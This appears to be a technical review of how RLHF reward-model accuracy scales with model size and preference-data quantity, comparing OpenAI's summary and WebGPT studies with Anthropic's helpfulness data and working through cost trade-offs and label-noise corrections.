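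How PMP itself improves with scale received less attention, though Askell and colleagues did plot the loss after PMP against model size. *WorldPM* (2025), a study of models trained on votes from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Quora, therefore overstates slightly when it describes the question as unexplored in the 2021 work. In the 2021 plot, the 52-billion-parameter model did worse than the trend of the smaller ones implied. Askell and colleagues did not know why, but suggested too little data, a limit on how predictable the votes are, or poorly chosen training settings as possible causes. The 52-billion-parameter model still gained more from PMP on later tasks than the smaller ones did.

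### The dialogue comparisons

Bai and colleagues collected comparisons in three batches, using better models to write the responses each time. The first batch came from a 52-billion-parameter model trained to respond as if its prompt contained a long set of example conversations with a polite, helpful assistant. The second came from best-of-n selection, using a preference model trained on the first batch. The third came from policies trained with reinforcement learning.

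| Batch | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best-of-n (rejection sampling) | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | 22,000 | none |

The size sweep used the first two batches, which Anthropic called the static dataset. It contains about 96,000 helpfulness and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons, and the standard split kept 5% of them for testing. Nearly all the responses came from 52-billion-parameter models, whereas people and much smaller models had written many of the texts in the summary data.

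Better responses were harder to tell apart. Anthropic's final preference model, trained on all three batches, was 74% accurate on held-out comparisons from the base batch, 70% on the best-of-n batch and 67% on the online batch. A team that keeps collecting comparisons from its latest policy may therefore see validation accuracy fall while its preference model improves. Accuracy was also slightly higher for the first response in a conversation than for later ones, where it was almost constant.

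### Reading data scaling from one training run

Bai and colleagues trained each model in a single pass through the comparisons at a fixed learning rate and measured test accuracy along the way. After 20,000 comparisons, a model has trained only on those, once each, so its accuracy at that point estimates what a dataset of 20,000 would have achieved. They could therefore plot accuracy against the amount of data with one run per model size, rather than a separate run for each amount.

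This takes much less compute than OpenAI's method, but the points on a curve are not independent, because an unlucky order of comparisons early in the run can affect every later measurement. The method also assumes that someone with only 20,000 comparisons would train the same way, though they might lower the learning rate towards the end or choose a different one.

Reward model accuracy on the mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons rose roughly log-linearly with both dataset size and parameter count. The trends were more regular when the researchers trained on only one kind of comparison. They published a formula for helpfulness alone.

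### The helpfulness formula

For a preference model with P parameters trained on D helpfulness comparisons, Bai and colleagues fitted

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 · log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 · log(D / (8 · 10⁴)).

The first term is the accuracy of a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 80,000 comparisons, since both logarithms are then zero. Anthropic's largest model had 52 billion parameters and should score about 71.5% with the same data. In the other two terms, each halving of the parameters or the comparisons lowers the predicted accuracy. Accuracy is a fraction here, so the gains are in percentage points. It was unclear whether OpenAI's figures were too.

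Their size depends on the base of the logarithm. The value that Bai and colleagues give for log(64) points to the natural logarithm, and their conversion of chess-style Elo ratings into preference model scores confirms it. They multiply the ratings by (log 10)/400, which they give as about 1/174. This matches the natural logarithm, since 400/2.303 is about 174, while in base 10 the factor would be 1/400.

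| | Natural logarithm | Base 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain per doubling of parameters | 0.49 points | 0.21 points |
| Gain per doubling of comparisons | 1.04 points | 0.45 points |
| Gain from 13M to 52B parameters | 5.8 points | 2.5 points |
| Gain from 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons | 3.1 points | 1.4 points |
| Accuracy of the 13M model with 80,000 comparisons | 65.7% | 69.3% |
| Accuracy of the 52B model with 80,000 comparisons | 71.5% | 71.8% |

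The ratio between the two gains is 0.015/0.007, or about 2.1, whichever base is right. Because both coefficients are rounded, the ratio could be anywhere from about 1.9 to 2.4. The coefficient printed as 0.007 could be between 0.0065 and 0.0075, which allows a gain of 0.45 to 0.52 points per doubling of parameters. The true uncertainty is larger, because these ranges reflect only rounding and the paper gives no standard errors for the coefficients.

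The accuracies on the separate batches offer a rough check on the formula's constant. The average of 74% on the base batch and 70% on the best-of-n batch, weighted by the number of helpfulness comparisons in each, is about 72%. The formula gives 71.7% for the 52-billion-parameter model trained on 95% of the static helpfulness data. This comparison doesn't test the slopes, because both logarithms are close to zero at that model and data size.

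### Other models trained on the same data

Anthropic released its comparisons, and researchers have since trained other model families on them. *More RLHF, More Trust* (2024) used a public reward model built on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The reward model was 69% accurate after training on about 100,000 of Anthropic's comparisons. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) trained models from the open Pythia and Qwen2.5 families on 20,000 comparisons from the base batch. Each of these models read both conversations in one prompt and picked the better one, instead of scoring each response separately.

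The table compares their accuracies with those the formula gives for the same sizes and amounts of data. The Pythia and Qwen2.5 figures are for helpfulness.

| Model | Comparisons | Measured accuracy | Formula, natural logarithm | Formula, base 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6B | about 100,000 | 69% | 70.4% | 71.3% |
| Pythia, 7.6M | 20,000 | 60.9% | 63.3% | 68.2% |
| Pythia, 11.6B | 20,000 | 60.9% | 68.4% | 70.4% |
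| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 20,000 | 67.0% | 66.2% | 69.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 20,000 | 71.0% | 68.5% | 70.5% |

The natural logarithm comes closer in four of the five cases. That is modest support, since the pretraining data, training methods and test sets all differ from Anthropic's. The paper's use of "log" is stronger evidence, and the natural-logarithm figures are the ones to use.

The gains per doubling of model size differ more than the accuracies themselves. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, the larger Qwen2.5 model is 4 points more accurate on helpfulness than the smaller one, or about 0.8 points per doubling. The two Pythia models have the same accuracy although their sizes are more than ten doublings apart. Each helpfulness figure has a standard error of about 1 point if it comes from all of the roughly 2,200 usable validation comparisons. The Qwen2.5 gain is therefore compatible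 with Anthropic's 0.5 points per doubling, but the flat Pythia result is not. On harmlessness, both families gained about 0.9 points per doubling. The gain from a larger model evidently depends on the family and the task, even when the comparisons come from a single project.

The formula also assumes that every model size benefits equally from more data. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained reward models with about 350 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on Anthropic's comparisons and three other preference datasets. On all four datasets, the 7-billion-parameter models gained less from each doubling of the data than the smaller ones did. The sizes came from different model families, so size may not be the only reason. If the same is true of Anthropic's models, the formula's 1 point per doubling of comparisons is too low for the small models and too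 high for the 52-billion-parameter one.

Shen and colleagues also found signs that Anthropic's labels are noisier than in some of the other datasets, and that its paired responses are often very similar. Both would make the labelers' choices hard to predict for a model of any size. In the original project, crowdworkers and Anthropic's researchers agreed only about 63% of the time.

### Mixing helpfulness and harmlessness

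Trends were less regular on the mixed data because people prefer different behaviour in the two kinds of comparison. They usually prefer a detailed, practical answer when the request is for advice on a job application, but not when it is for help robbing a bank. Bai and colleagues found that preference models trained on only one kind of comparison had accuracy far below 50% on the other.

The researchers trained preference models on mixtures that ranged from all helpfulness comparisons to all harmlessness comparisons in steps of 10%, with 42,000 comparisons in each mixture. Larger models were more accurate on both kinds, and their accuracy depended less on the proportions. The researchers suggest that a preference model may in effect first classify the conversation as one kind or the other and then apply the matching standard. Larger models may be better at the first step.

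In a second experiment, Bai and colleagues kept the data the same and gave the harmlessness loss more weight. Raising the weight from 1 to 10 lowered helpfulness accuracy by 7.4% for the 13-million-parameter model and by 1.5% for the 52-billion-parameter model. They describe the first change both as a 7.4% fall in accuracy and as a 7.4% rise in the error rate, which is consistent only if they mean percentage points.

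The gap between the smallest and largest models therefore widened by 5.9 points, or about 0.5 points per doubling of parameters, which is as large as the effect of size in the helpfulness formula. A sweep on mixed data could show roughly twice the gain per doubling simply because its designers weighted harmlessness more heavily.

Mixing datasets does not always cause this problem. Large preference models trained on both the dialogue comparisons and OpenAI's summaries did as well on each dataset as models trained on that dataset alone.

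### The jump on OpenAI's summaries

Bai and colleagues also repeated the sweep on the summaries alone. Accuracy rose sharply somewhere between the models with a few hundred million parameters and those with a few billion, so a straight line does not fit the results. The family has only two models in the middle of this range, with 810 million and 2.7 billion parameters, which is too few to tell whether accuracy jumped suddenly or climbed steeply over a short range.

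They suggest that it might be connected to the size of the model that generated the summaries, which they give as 6 billion parameters. This is plausible, since a preference model much smaller than the summarizer may fail to detect differences that a larger one would detect. But summaries from OpenAI's 6.7-billion-parameter model were rare in OpenAI's final training set, and many more came from models with 750 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The public release contains additional pairs, so its proportions may differ. If summarizer size does matter, those two smaller models are better candidates, and their sizes fall within the range where accuracy changed.

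PMP is another possible cause. In the 2021 experiments, it helped models above about 1 billion parameters and did little for smaller ones, at least when comparisons were scarce. That pattern would produce a change in the same range. OpenAI didn't use PMP in its sweep on summaries, and its researchers described the effect of size with a single figure, 1.8% per doubling. PMP can't be the whole explanation if its benefit had mostly disappeared by the end of training, when the models had seen tens of thousands of pairs. Repeating the 2022 sweep on summaries without PMP would show how much of the change it caused.

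## More parameters or more comparisons: turning the gains into a budget

A developer whose reward model is not accurate enough can train a larger one or pay for more comparisons. The early sweeps give a rough idea of how much larger the model or the comparison dataset must be to gain a percentage point of accuracy.

| | Reddit summaries (2020) | WebGPT answers (2021) | Anthropic helpfulness (2022) |
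|---|---|---|---|
| Gain per doubling of parameters (b) | 1.8 points | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Sizes tested | 160M to 13B | 760M to 175B | 13M to 52B |
| Gain per doubling of comparisons (c) | 1.1 points | 1.8 points | 1.0 points |
| Comparisons used | 8,000 to 64,000 | up to about 16,000 | up to about 91,000 |
| Exchange rate, 2^(b/c) | 3.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

### The exchange rate

The last row shows how many times more comparisons a developer needs to match one doubling of the parameters. In the log-linear formula, doubling the parameters adds b points, and multiplying the comparisons by k adds c · log₂(k) points. The two gains are equal when

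c · log₂(k) = b, so k = 2^(b/c).

In the 2020 study, doubling the model size raised accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, and doubling the number of comparisons raised it by about 1.1. The ratio of these gains is 1.64, and 2^1.64 is about 3.1, so a developer would need about 3.1 times as many comparisons to match the gain from doubling the model. At the WebGPT rates, the developer would need only 17% more comparisons.

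The gap between the studies widens quickly for larger changes. Multiplying the parameters by m raises accuracy as much as multiplying the comparisons by m^(b/c), so making a model ten times larger is equivalent to using 43 times the comparisons at the 2020 rates, 2.9 times at Anthropic's and 1.7 times at WebGPT's.

The exchange rate is a ratio of gains, so two ambiguities in the original papers barely affect it. It is the same whether Anthropic's logarithm is natural or base 10, and nearly the same whether OpenAI's percentages are points or relative increases, provided both gains use the same convention.

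### Two more points for a 6-billion-parameter model

Suppose a reward model with 6 billion parameters, trained on 20,000 comparisons, needs to be 2 points more accurate. At the 2020 rates, that takes 2/1.8 = 1.11 doublings of the parameters, which brings the model to about 13 billion. Getting the 2 points from data instead takes 2/1.1 = 1.82 doublings of the comparisons, for a total of about 70,000. The table gives the same calculation for all three studies, using the natural logarithm for Anthropic's.

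| Rates used | Larger model, still 20,000 comparisons | More comparisons, still 6B parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 13B (at the edge of the tested range) | 70,000 (just outside it) |
| WebGPT | 190B (outside) | 43,000 (far outside) |
| Anthropic helpfulness | 104B (outside) | 76,000 (inside) |

Only two of the six answers fall within the ranges the researchers tested. Applying the WebGPT rates here is especially speculative, because even the starting point of 20,000 comparisons exceeds the roughly 16,000 that Nakano and colleagues used for training.

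The estimates for model size differ by a factor of nearly 15, compared with less than two for data, because the gains from larger models are small. The number of doublings needed is the target divided by the gain per doubling, so a small gain makes that number large and very sensitive to error. If WebGPT's gain per doubling of parameters were 0.5 points instead of "roughly 0.4%", the required model would shrink from about 190 billion parameters to 96 billion.

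Gaining 1 point from a larger model and 1 point from more comparisons requires much smaller increases than gaining both points from one source. At the 2020 rates, 9 billion parameters and 38,000 comparisons would be enough. At Anthropic's rates, it would take 25 billion parameters and 39,000 comparisons. Both combinations lie inside the tested ranges. Each further doubling of either input requires twice as many additional parameters or comparisons as the one before but adds the same number of points, so increasing only one input soon becomes wasteful.

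### What labels and compute cost

A developer pays for a comparison once and can reuse it for every later reward model, whereas a larger reward model costs more to run for every response it scores.

Published label prices are mostly under a dollar. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) cites researchers who reported in 2024 that they paid $0.67 per comparison through Google Cloud's human annotation service. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) puts human annotation at $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, with each pair taking 10 seconds to 5 minutes. Harder judgements cost more. WebGPT's comparisons took about ten minutes each, which would cost $3.33 at an assumed wage of $20 an hour.

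Stiennon and colleagues report that reinforcement learning for their 6.7-billion-parameter policy took about 320 GPU-days, or 7,680 GPU-hours, and covered 1 million responses. The run also used a reward model and a value function, each the same size as the policy. The value function is a network that predicts the reward a response will earn, which makes training steadier. OpenAI started it from the reward model's parameters, so in that design a larger reward model also means a larger value function.

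Counting operations shows how much of the run went on each part. Let one unit be the cost of passing one response and its prompt through a 6.7-billion-parameter model. Training on the same text costs about three units, since working out the adjustments takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Each response then costs:

- 1 unit for the policy to write it
- 1 unit for the original policy's probabilities, which the KL penalty needs
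- 1 unit for the reward model's score
- 1 unit for the value function's prediction
- 24 units for training, because OpenAI made four passes over each batch with both the policy and the value function

The reward model accounts for 1 of the 28 total units, or about 4%. The reward model and the value function together account for 14, or half. These shares are approximate and probably a little too high, because a model writes one token at a time, which is slower than the arithmetic alone would imply.

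The two ways of gaining x points cost the same when

label price × D × (2^(x/c) − 1) = GPU price × h × n × (2^(x/b) − 1).

Here D is the current number of comparisons, n is the number of reinforcement learning runs, and h is the part of each run's GPU-hours that grows with the size of the reward model. Based on OpenAI's run, h is about 274 if only the reward model grows (7,680/28) and 3,840 if the value function grows too. The left side is the cost of extra labels, and the right side is the cost of extra compute.

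GPU prices vary a great deal between buyers, so the next table gives the price at which a larger model and more comparisons would cost the same. It uses the 6-billion-parameter example and assumes a 2-point gain in accuracy, one reinforcement learning run, labels at the 2024 price of $0.67, and OpenAI's 2020 GPU-hours.

| Rates used | Extra labels | Break-even price per GPU-hour, larger reward model only | Break-even price per GPU-hour, larger value function too |
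|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | $33,500 | $105 | $7.50 |
| WebGPT | $15,400 | $1.80 | $0.13 |
| Anthropic helpfulness | $37,500 | $8.30 | $0.60 |

For a developer who pays less than the break-even price per GPU-hour, the larger model is the better purchase. At the 2020 rates, it is clearly better if only the reward model grows. At the WebGPT rates, more labels are nearly always better, although WebGPT's own slow comparisons would raise its break-even prices fivefold, to about $9 and $0.64. Newer GPUs do the same work in fewer hours than those of 2020, which raises all the break-even prices.

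The number of runs matters as much as the prices, because doing ten runs instead of one divides every threshold by ten. Developers rarely stop at one run. Bai and colleagues retrained their preference models and policies from scratch roughly weekly for about five weeks. But their experiments on the robustness of reinforcement learning used only about 200,000 responses per run, a fifth of OpenAI's number.

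Developers can save the compute a larger value function requires by choosing an algorithm that doesn't need one. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) compared OpenAI's algorithm, PPO, with GRPO, which scores each response relative to others to the same prompt. The average benchmark scores of the resulting policies differed by no more than 0.3 points.

The formula leaves out the computation needed to train the reward model, which is small for a single run. Each comparison contains two responses, and training on each response takes three units, so training a model of 6.7 billion parameters on 20,000 comparisons takes 120,000 units, compared with 1 million units for scoring 1 million responses. Repeating the training to try many learning rates and random seeds, as OpenAI did, could take as much computation as the scoring. More comparisons also lengthen training. At the 2020 rates,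 training the 6-billion-parameter model on 70,000 comparisons takes about 60% more computation than training the 13-billion-parameter one on 20,000.

With best-of-n selection, the reward model has to score n answers to every question for as long as people use the system. Nakano and colleagues compared ways of using a fixed amount of compute per question and found it efficient to pair larger models with more samples, with 4 answers at 760 million parameters, 16 at 13 billion and 64 at 175 billion. They changed the policy and the reward model together, so these results do not show how large the reward model alone should be. Still, a developer who enlarges the reward model may need the extra scoring compute 64 times per question.

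### Dividing a budget between the two

A developer starting from nothing can use a simpler rule. Adding 1% to the parameters raises accuracy in proportion to b and costs 1% of whatever the project spends on reward model compute. Adding 1% to the comparisons raises accuracy in proportion to c and costs 1% of what it spends on labels. The mix is cheapest when a dollar buys the same improvement either way, which requires

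compute spending / label spending = b/c.

At the 2020 rates of accuracy gain, 62% of the budget should go to compute and 38% to labels. The compute share falls to 32% at Anthropic's rates and 18% at WebGPT's. These shares do not depend on the budget's size or on prices, although prices affect how many parameters and labels the budget buys.

The same rule can be used to check an existing project. Suppose it has 20,000 comparisons, which would cost $13,400 to replace at $0.67 each. The balanced spending on reward model compute over the project's life is then about $21,900 at the 2020 rates, $6,300 at Anthropic's and $3,000 at WebGPT's. If planned spending is much lower, the project can probably gain more from a larger model than from extra labels. Pretrained models come in only a few sizes, so the choice is often between a model that is somewhat too small and one that is somewhat too large.

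### What the extra spending does for the policy

These calculations treat a point of accuracy as equally valuable wherever it comes from. The policy may not benefit equally.

Hou and colleagues trained reward models with 9 and 32 billion parameters on the same data and used each to improve the same 9-billion-parameter policy. With PPO and four responses per prompt, the policy's average score over five benchmarks of reasoning, coding and knowledge rose from 50.7 to 52.3 with the smaller reward model and to 53.5 with the larger. Sampling 16 responses per prompt with the smaller reward model gave 53.0. By the accounting above, using the larger reward model would also take less compute than sampling the extra responses. It would multiply the compute for a run by about 2.3, even with a larger value function, compared with four for the extra responses.

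That result supports using a larger reward model, but mainly for questions with definite answers. On AlignBench, a test of general chat quality, the smaller reward model produced the better policy. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger one may have learned the noise in the human preferences. If so, someone training a chat assistant should be wary of using a larger reward model before improving the labels.

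Larger preference models may also be harder for a policy to exploit, which accuracy does not measure. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a preference model on each half, and used one to train policies and the other to check them. They concluded that larger preference models are more robust, based partly on the finding that larger checking models gave more widely separated scores to policies of different sizes. This evidence is indirect, since a model can spread its scores further apart without being harder to exploit.

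The return on more comparisons depends on how far the policy may move from its starting point. In the theoretical model of Aouad and colleagues, the improvement in true reward cannot exceed

σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

M is the number of comparisons, K is the cap on KL divergence, σ is the spread of true reward among responses, and p is the probability that a given response is relevant to a given prompt. The bound applies to any reward model, whatever its size. Going from 20,000 to 70,000 comparisons raises the data term of the bound by about 6% if every response is relevant to every prompt, and by about 15% if one in a thousand is. This raises the overall bound only if K is large enough. Best-of-64 selection has a KL divergence of 3.2, which is below the data term in both cases, so more comparisons cannot raise its bound, though they can still help an imperfect reward model get closer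 to it.

### Whether size changes the value of data

The budget formula simply adds the gains from size and data, so on a plot of accuracy against model size, the curves for different amounts of data would be parallel. An additional term allows for the alternative:

accuracy = a + b · log₂(P/P₀) + c · log₂(D/D₀) + e · log₂(P/P₀) · log₂(D/D₀).

P₀ is the starting number of parameters, and D₀ is the starting number of comparisons. If e is negative, parameters and comparisons are partial substitutes, so adding more of one reduces the benefit of adding more of the other. If e is positive, adding more of one increases the benefit of adding more of the other.

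If e is −0.1 points, a developer who starts at 6 billion parameters and 20,000 comparisons and gains accuracy at Anthropic's rates would still pay the same to gain 2 points from parameters alone or comparisons alone, because the extra term is zero unless both increase. But after growing to 76,000 comparisons, the developer would gain only 0.3 points from the next doubling of parameters instead of 0.5. The additive formula would therefore overstate the benefit of increasing both. It could also mislead a developer who starts far from the model sizes and amounts of data at which the researchers measured the gains.

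None of the three studies reports an estimate of e. Stiennon and colleagues summarised their four data curves with one gain for size and one for data, which suggests that the curves were roughly parallel, but they didn't test this. Bai and colleagues say that accuracy "can be roughly fit" by their additive formula. They also cite earlier findings that larger models learn more efficiently from limited data. Those findings don't settle the sign of e, because a larger model's lead could stay the same at every amount of data, as the additive formula predicts, or shrink as the smaller model catches up.

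The evidence from other experiments leans towards a negative e. Shen and colleagues' largest reward models gained less from extra data than their smaller ones, and Anthropic's preference model pretraining would have a similar effect. The sharp change on Anthropic's summary data is a different problem, because no single b would fit it even with the amount of data held constant.

Larger reward models are still more accurate when trained on far more data. Liu and colleagues trained reward models on 26 million preference pairs, about 400 times as many as OpenAI had in 2020, with language models doing most of the labeling and filtering. Their Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters averaged 70.9, 75.2, 77.8 and 79.3 on seven benchmarks. The gain per doubling of model size fell from 2.9 points to 2.1 and then to 1.5. Some of these benchmarks require choosing the best of several responses,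 so the gains aren't directly comparable with those from the early sweeps. But the decline is a reason not to assume a constant gain per doubling for much larger models.

The value of more data also depends on what the data contains. Liu and colleagues found that 12 million uncurated pairs added almost nothing. Hou and colleagues varied the training data for a reward model that judged solutions to mathematics problems, using up to 11,000 questions and 40 solutions to each. For the same total number of solutions, more questions worked better than more solutions per question. At Anthropic's rate of about four comparisons per conversation, 20,000 more comparisons would cover only about 5,000 new conversations. A developer budgeting by the comparison should therefore check how many new prompts the money will buy.

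## How far the reported gains can be trusted

The measured gain in accuracy from doubling a reward model's size was 1.8, 0.4 and 0.5 points in the three sweeps, and their results also differ on whether size or data helps more. Small test sets, unreliable labels and differences in training could all contribute, but rough calculations show that most of these effects are too small to explain the disagreement.

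### Sampling error

If a reward model ranks a share p of n test pairs correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 70% accuracy on WebGPT's 5,500 evaluation comparisons, this is √(0.7 × 0.3/5,500), or about 0.6 points. The standard error of the difference between two models with separate test sets of that size is √2 times larger, about 0.9 points. In WebGPT, accuracy rose by about 3 points in total across the three model sizes. The 95% range for that gain would be about 1.4 to 4.9 points, or 0.2 to 0.6 points per doubling of model size. Size almost certainly helped, but the gain per doubling is uncertain by a factor of three.

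Testing every model on the same pairs reduces this error. Two models usually make the same choice, and those pairs add nothing to the difference between their accuracies. If the models disagree on a share d of the n pairs, the standard error of the difference is about √(d/n). Stiennon and colleagues report that their 1.3- and 6.7-billion-parameter reward models chose the same summary 78.8% of the time on ordinary Reddit pairs, so d was about 0.21. At that rate, two models would disagree on 1,166 of 5,500 pairs, and a model that was 2 points better would be right on 638 of them and wrong on 528. The standard error of the difference falls from 0.9 to 0.6 points, as if the test set had doubled in size. For WebGPT, this would narrow the range to about 0.25 to 0.55 points per doubling of model size.

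The same method can be applied to OpenAI's three sets of Reddit pairs, whose printed standard errors imply sizes of about 560, 1,800 and 570 pairs. Moving from 1.3 to 6.7 billion parameters raised agreement with labelers by 5.0 ± 1.9, 2.2 ± 1.1 and 4.9 ± 2.2 points. The average, weighted toward the more precise estimates, is 3.2 ± 0.9 points, or 1.3 ± 0.4 per doubling of model size. That is compatible with the sweep's 1.8 and probably above the gains in the other two studies.

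Anthropic's gain is the most precisely measured of the three. Its helpfulness test set had about 4,800 comparisons, and with seven models spanning twelve doublings in size, the slope is accurate to within about 0.06 points per doubling. There were about four comparisons per conversation, and those from the same conversation resemble one another. Even if each conversation counted only once, the error would be about 0.12 points, too small for chance in the choice of test pairs to make a slope of 0.5 look like 1.8.

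These formulas don't account for random variation between training runs. On average, the best of ten random seeds beats the mean by about 1.5 standard deviations, and the best of three by about 0.8. If accuracy had a standard deviation of 1 point across seeds, and OpenAI had kept the best of ten for its largest model but the best of only three for its smallest, the measured effect of size would be about 0.7 points too high, or 0.1 points per doubling.

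### How label noise shrinks a gain

Validation accuracy counts a correct ranking as an error whenever the labeler made a mistake. Suppose that each label is wrong with probability e, regardless of the pair and of what the reward model chose. A reward model that truly picks the better response with probability a will match the label in two cases: when both are right and when both are wrong. Its measured accuracy is therefore

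m = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + (1 − 2e)a.

If a fraction e of the labels are wrong and a larger model raises true accuracy from a₁ to a₂, measured accuracy rises by (1 − 2e)(a₂ − a₁). With 20% of labels wrong, a true gain of 2 points is measured as 1.2 points.

Nobody observes e directly, but agreement between two people gives an estimate. If both make errors independently at the same rate, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

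A = (1 − e)² + e², and therefore 2A − 1 = (1 − 2e)².

The factor that shrinks the gains is then √(2A − 1).

In the 2020 study, individual labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time on pairs from the 1.3-billion-parameter summarizer. Across the whole training set, two labelers agreed 72% of the time. WebGPT's labelers agreed with each other 73% of the time and with researchers 74%. Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues call poor. The table divides the reported gains by the factors corresponding to these agreement rates.

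| Study and agreement used | Factor | Gain per doubling of parameters, reported → corrected | Gain per doubling of comparisons, reported → corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 77% | 0.73 | 1.8 → 2.4 | 1.1 → 1.5 |
| Reddit summaries, 72% | 0.66 | 1.8 → 2.7 | 1.1 → 1.7 |
| WebGPT, 73% | 0.68 | 0.4 → 0.6 | 1.8 → 2.7 |
| Anthropic helpfulness, 63% | 0.51 | 0.5 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 2.0 |

Before the correction, the gain from size in OpenAI's summary study is 3.7 times the gain in Anthropic's. Correcting with the 77% figure lowers that ratio to 2.6. The corrected gains would be equal only if Anthropic's agreement rate were about 52%, which is barely better than guessing. WebGPT's labelers agreed about as often as those in the summary study, so noise explains almost none of the difference between OpenAI's two results.

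Noise in the test labels also cannot explain why model size matters more than data in some studies and less in others. Within one study, noise shrinks the accuracy gains from size and from data by the same factor, so it doesn't change their ratio or how much extra data gives the same gain as a given increase in model size.

Noise in the training labels is a separate problem. Shen and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected responses in some training pairs and found that, up to a point, this had little effect on reward model performance. The models became less confident, but a choice counts as correct whenever the model gives the preferred response a probability above 50%. If noise makes each comparison worth a fixed fraction of a clean one, it lowers the constant in the log-linear formula without changing the gain per doubling.

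### Where the noise correction could fail

The 63% figure comes from only about 320 comparisons, so its standard error is 2.7 points. Bai and colleagues also suspect the sample was unrepresentative, because their preference models were several percent less accurate on it than on the full test set. If the true figure were 68%, Anthropic's corrected gain would be 0.8 points and the summary study's would be 3.0 times as large. If it were 58%, Anthropic's corrected gain would be 1.2 points and the summary study's would be 2.0 times as large.

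The researchers may have erred less often than the labelers. If they never erred, the factor would be 2A − 1, without the square root, and the corrected gains would be 3.3 points for the summaries and 1.9 for Anthropic, still a ratio of 1.8. Or OpenAI's researchers may have been less consistent than its labelers. They agreed with one another 73% of the time (with a standard error of 4 points), less often than they agreed with the labelers.

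Errors in the labels may not be independent. OpenAI trained its labelers to choose as the researchers did and told them when their choices differed. Researchers who had discussed the comparisons agreed about 95% of the time. But people who share a convention can make the same mistakes, and their agreement then makes the labels look more accurate than they are.

A constant error rate is also unrealistic, since people make more mistakes when two responses are nearly equal. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates labelers this way, setting the probability of a correct label to σ(β × gap), where the gap is the difference between the two responses' true scores. With the default β of 1, a gap of 0.5 gives a correct label 62% of the time, and a gap of 3 gives one 95% of the time. Measured against these labels, an accuracy gain on the close pairs shrinks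 to about a quarter of its true size, while a gain on the clear pairs loses only about a tenth. If larger models improve mainly on close pairs, as seems likely, a correction that assumes a constant error rate is too small. This could matter most for Anthropic, whose paired responses were often very similar.

Not all disagreement between labelers is error. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes noise, such as lapses of attention or unclear instructions, from disagreement that arises because the task calls on people's own beliefs and experience. OpenAI's paper contains a borderline case. A bride-to-be without a mother worries about crying while she tries on wedding dresses in front of her future mother-in-law. One summary conveys more of her situation but wrongly says she has doubts about trying on dresses. The other is accurate but omits most of the story.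 Four labelers preferred the first and three the second. For such pairs, the "true" answer in the formula can only mean the majority's choice, so a corrected gain measures progress at predicting that choice.

Reward models seem overconfident on pairs that annotators disagree about. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that they scored the two responses about as far apart as when annotators agreed, even when trained on every annotator's label. Predicting the majority preference more accurately would not correct this.

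### How far the 2020 trend could continue

Label noise also limits measured accuracy. A reward model that always picked the better response would score 1 − e, where e is the labelers' error rate. Two labelers agree less often than that, because either one can make an error, while a perfect model makes none. At 72% agreement, the limit is about 83%. OpenAI's 6.7-billion-parameter reward model could therefore approach the accuracy of a single human and still have room to improve.

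The next table extends the 2020 trend to 175 billion parameters, the size of WebGPT's largest reward model. That is 4.7 doublings from 6.7 billion, so at 1.8 points per doubling, accuracy would rise by 8.5 points.

| Reddit pairs written by | Two labelers agree | Limit, 1 − e | 6.7B reward model | Trend at 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B summarizer | 68.6% | 80% | 70.8% | 79% |
| 6.7B summarizer | 70.8% | 82% | 69.7% | 78% |
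| 6.7B policy after reinforcement learning | 60.4% | 73% | 62.3% | 71% |

On the first set, the extended trend ends about 1 point below the limit. To score that well, the reward model would have to pick the truly better summary about 98% of the time. If accuracy kept rising at the same rate, it would pass the limit before model size doubled again. The model would also score well above a group of at least three labelers, who matched another labeler's choice 74.4% of the time. The gains must therefore slow at some point, probably well before 175 billion parameters.

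That bend does not explain why WebGPT, whose model sizes go up to 175 billion parameters, found such a small gain. If each doubling of model size on the first set removes a constant share of the remaining distance to the limit, the two measured models imply a share of about 16%. Growing from 760 million to 175 billion parameters would then add about 12.6 points, or 1.6 per doubling. WebGPT's gain was a quarter of that.

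The same limit casts doubt on Anthropic's agreement figure. If researchers and crowdworkers agreed only 63% of the time, even a perfect preference model would score only about 75.5%. Anthropic's final preference model scored 74% on the first batch of comparisons, which would mean it picked the truly better response about 97% of the time. The researchers and crowdworkers more likely applied different standards, and the crowdworkers were probably more consistent than the 63% figure suggests. If so, the noise correction for Anthropic is too large, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's gains from model size differ by more than the corrected figures show.

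### How large an error would change the ranking

Reward model accuracy rose more with model size than with data in OpenAI's summary study, but more with data in WebGPT and Anthropic's helpfulness sweep. A difference in training can explain this disagreement only if it had a large enough effect on accuracy. The table shows how wrong each study's results would have to be for the gains from size and data to be equal.

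| | Error in the effect of size | Or error in the effect of data, over three doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 4.4 points too high over 6.3 doublings | 2.1 points too low |
| WebGPT | 11 points too low over 7.8 doublings | 4.2 points too high |
| Anthropic helpfulness | 6.6 points too low over 12 doublings | 1.7 points too high |

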